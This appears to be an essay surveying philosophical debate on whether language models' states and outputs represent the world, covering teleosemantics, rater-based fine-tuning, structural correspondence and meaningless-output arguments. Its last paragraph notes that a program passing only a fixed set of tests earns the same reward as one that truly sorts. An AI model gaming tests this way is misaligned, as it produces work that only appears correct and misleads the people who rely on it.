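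A model that gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.01 has an average penalty of 2.00 bits. Pre-training therefore favours a model that reproduces the common mistake over this one, which is nearly always right about Australia's capital.

So pre-training selects for matching the text, as the ICML paper's conclusion requires, but it doesn't follow that every inner state represents only the text. Natural selection favours frogs that leave offspring, but a frog's visual state can still represent flies, because catching flies was how frogs did so. Similarly, a state that tracked the true capital could help a model predict text, including text that contains mistakes. Williams describes a possible model that starts from the true capital and then adjusts its output if the text's author seems bad at geography. Whether real models work like this depends on their inner workings, which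 we can't determine from the training score.

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hasn't spread and nobody has retrained the model. "Warsaw" is still the most probable word after "the capital of Poland is", so it is the right output if the model's task is to predict text, but the wrong one if its task is to give true answers. Williams thinks fine-tuning can give a model the second task, because whether answers are true and appropriate affects which ones the training reinforces.

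But raters who hadn't heard about Kraków would also prefer "Warsaw", so the example separates the world from the text but not from the raters' beliefs. Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, one true and one false, and always choose the answer they believe, and their beliefs are correct in 95% of cases. A model that always gave the true answer would win 95% of the comparisons, while a model that always gave the answer the raters believed would win all of them.

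This reverses the result for the monkeys that watched moving dots. Their juice depended on the dots, so matching the motion on the screen would have earned them more than matching the pattern on the retina. In fine-tuning, the facts affect the reward only through what the raters believe. If we look only at the reward, the ICML paper's conclusion fits fine-tuning better than Coelho Mollo and Millière's.

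When a teacher praises a pupil for answering "Paris", the teacher is rewarding agreement with the teacher's own beliefs, but the pupil acquires a belief about France. The same reasoning may wrongly imply that the pupil's belief is about the teacher. One explanation for why it is about France is that the pupil later uses it for other purposes, such as catching a train, whose success depends on where places really are.

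A model's states would have a similar history if developers kept or retrained models according to how well people fared when they acted on the answers. Someone who follows a model's directions across Paris is like a bee that follows another bee's dance. Companies probably do something like this when they decide which models to keep, but they select whole models, which gives little reason to assign content to any particular state.

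The ICML paper argues that, at least in the case of understanding, a system can be competent in matters to do with the world even if its states aren't directed at the world. It doesn't infer that models lack such competence.

### A borrowed connection

Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* (volume dated 2023, published in 2026) replies directly to Coelho Mollo and Millière. Cojocariu grants that training is a kind of selection but asks what it selects for. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, so the animal whose states concern flies is also the one that needs them. When a language model is trained, the raters have contact with the world, and the model receives only a number reflecting their judgement of a piece of text. Its history of selection is therefore connected to the world through them. Cojocariu concludes that teleosemantics loses its explanatory force when philosophers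 extend it from frogs and bees to language models.

Borrowing a standard of success isn't obviously a problem in itself. The experimenters set the monkeys' standard, yet the monkeys' states could still represent motion, because the juice depended on the dots. Raters are a problem because the reward depends on what they believe, and on this point the ICML paper has the stronger case. Selected functions depend on why a state persisted, not on whether the system benefits from the reward. This answers a possible objection from Cojocariu, that a monkey benefits from juice but a model gets no similar benefit from high scores.

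Cojocariu also argues that having causes in the world is different from being coupled to it. If the fly goes away, the frog's cells stop firing, whereas a model's parameters stay the same until somebody trains it on new text. If settlers took a language model to Mars, it would keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air. This lack of coupling distinguishes P from a perception, but it distinguishes P less sharply from a memory or a belief. A settler who missed the news about Kraków would have an out-of-date belief about Poland that was false but not meaningless. The Mars example therefore doesn't show that P isn't about the world.

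These arguments rest on Cojocariu's view that minds connect with the world through an organism's own experience, before it has any language. A child who learns the word "cat" has already met cats, and the word attaches to what the child retained from meeting them. If that is right, no training on text could be enough, whatever the training selected for. But this view is a reason to reject teleosemantics as an account of grounding, and someone who accepts teleosemantics will want an independent argument for the view.

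### Making use of a matching structure

We can ask about the relations among many states instead of about one state at a time. A structural correspondence is a mapping from inner states to outside things that preserves a pattern of relations. In one study that Williams discusses, the similarities among language models' activations for colour words partly matched the similarities among the colours themselves. In another, researchers could read the locations of places and the dates of events from a model's activations. Along one direction in those activations, events were ordered by date.

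Williams argues that such a match isn't enough for representation. Structural correspondences are very common, and the distances among a frog's neural states could by chance match the distances among asteroids in another galaxy. A more realistic problem is that people's use of "turquoise" and "navy" already reflects how the colours are related, so a model that had picked up only the patterns of word use would match the colours too, as a side effect.

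The correspondence determines what the inner states represent only if the system exploits it. Williams divides this into two requirements. Later processing must be sensitive to the relations among the inner states, and the system's success at its task must depend on how closely those relations match the ones in the world.

There is some evidence of sensitivity. Merullo and colleagues found that certain models produced a country's capital by adding a particular vector, a list of numbers, to their activations. They extracted this vector while a model was answering a question about Poland and added it to the activations for other countries. Adding it to the activations for China, for example, produced "Beijing". The method often made the right capital more probable without making it the top answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect.

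Showing that success depends on a match with the world is harder for a language model, because it only receives and produces text. Williams proposes an experiment using cases where the facts and the word patterns differ. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to match either the true capitals or the word patterns more closely, and see which change improved its performance more.

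For a model with only pre-training, better performance would mean better predictions of text. Adjusting the model's inner state towards the true capitals could therefore improve performance the most only if the model used the true capitals as a step towards its predictions. For a fine-tuned model, Williams would instead measure performance by counting true and appropriate answers. Given how raters work, a third adjustment, towards what the raters believe, would also be worth testing.

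According to Williams, nobody has yet done quite this experiment. The closest is a study by Chen and colleagues, who moved models' activations for a city towards or away from the values that a probe associated with its real coordinates. Moving them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, and moving them closer helped slightly. But these models had only been pre-trained, so Williams thinks the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were as text, not whether they were true. They also didn't compare this effect with the effect of changing how well the activations matched word patterns. Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world, and that more experiments are needed to show whether they do.

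### Whether the outputs mean anything

Even if P represents a fact about France, the word "Paris" in the model's output might not. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meanings only when their producer has certain intentions, and that language models have none of these intentions. Their main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." When a person says this, her intentions determine whether "bat" means an animal or a piece of sports equipment, but they argue that nothing determines this when a model outputs the sentence. They extend the point to unambiguous words, because the same sounds or marks could mean different things under different conventions, and a speaker has to adopt one set of conventions.

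The intentions needn't be conscious or elaborate. A thought about the flying animal that leads Sita to speak is enough. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even this, partly because a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat a text is about. But that is true only of the first step. Ruyant explains in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* that later layers let the vectors for different words affect one another. The activations for "bat" can therefore differ between a sentence about caves and one about cricket.

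Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that having a different vector isn't enough for having a thought about a different thing. But then their argument depends on whether a model's states can represent animals, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say this is possible. If a state that represented the flying animal caused the output, it would resemble the simple kind of intention that Sita has.

In another argument, they imagine a community that writes exactly the same sentences as English speakers but means very different things by them. A model trained on this community's writing would have the same parameters and outputs as one trained on English, so they conclude that outputs aren't sensitive to meaning. A frog's visual states would also be the same if something other than flies had always produced the same patterns of light. On a historical theory, those states would then have a different content,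 but this is no reason to think the actual frog's states have none.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a stronger case when they discuss borrowing words from other people. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a student called Lucy who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. When she repeats this, she says something false about Peano, although she knows nothing else about him. They think a language model can refer to Peano in the same way, by belonging to a community that uses the name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that Lucy must also intend to use the name as others do. If she used it for her pet aardvark, she would no longer be referring to the mathematician.

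If they are right about that, a model could have inner states about the world but produce outputs without literal meanings. People could still learn from the outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that readers treat the text as if a competent speaker had written it, and that the meanings readers supply are often a good guide to the truth.

### Images, robots and checked answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière apply their argument to systems that use more than text, and conclude that neither images nor a robot body is necessary or sufficient for reference to the world. For example, they doubt that CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, refers to the world, because its training rewards only correct matches.

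This seems to conflict with their argument about pre-training. A dog is the common cause of a photograph of it and the photograph's caption, much as a rattlesnake is the common cause of the look and the rattle that Dretske's kangaroo rat detects. Tracking the dog would be an economical way to match the photograph to the caption. If economy can make a text model's states be about the world, it could presumably do the same for CLIP's.

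For robots, Coelho Mollo and Millière look at whether the robot's successes and failures affect the language model's training. In a system called SayCan, a language model breaks instructions into steps for a robot, but what the robot then does never changes the model, so the body adds nothing to what the model's states refer to. For RT-2, by contrast, the developers took a model that already handled images and text and fine-tuned it to control a robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière think this plausibly gives its states new functions concerned with physical objects. In a 2026 blog post about their paper, they say the same of more recent systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics. By the test of what the score depends on, training selects for something in the world if it scores the robot on whether a cup reaches a shelf, but for a match with recordings if it scores the robot on copying recorded movements.

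Cojocariu agrees that images are neither necessary nor sufficient, but for a different reason, arguing that what matters is how a system learns. Adding a camera to a system that learns from huge batches of data gives it sensory data, but not the series of personal encounters through which an animal develops its connection with the world.

None of these three authors discusses training in which a program checks the answers, for example by running a model's code against a set of tests. Coelho Mollo and Millière's reasoning extends naturally to it. Whether code passes a test depends on what the code does, not on what anyone believes about it, so this training avoids the objection that fine-tuning selects only for agreement with raters. The argument still holds even though people write the tests, since people also decided what would earn the monkeys juice. It wouldn't cover P, though, because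 a program that checks answers about capitals has to compare them with a list that records what its author believed.

Checking doesn't remove the distality problem for code either. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list of numbers, and the program is checked with 20 tests. A program that sorts only the lists in those tests would get the same reward as one that sorts every list. So the training rewards sorting only as a way of passing the tests.
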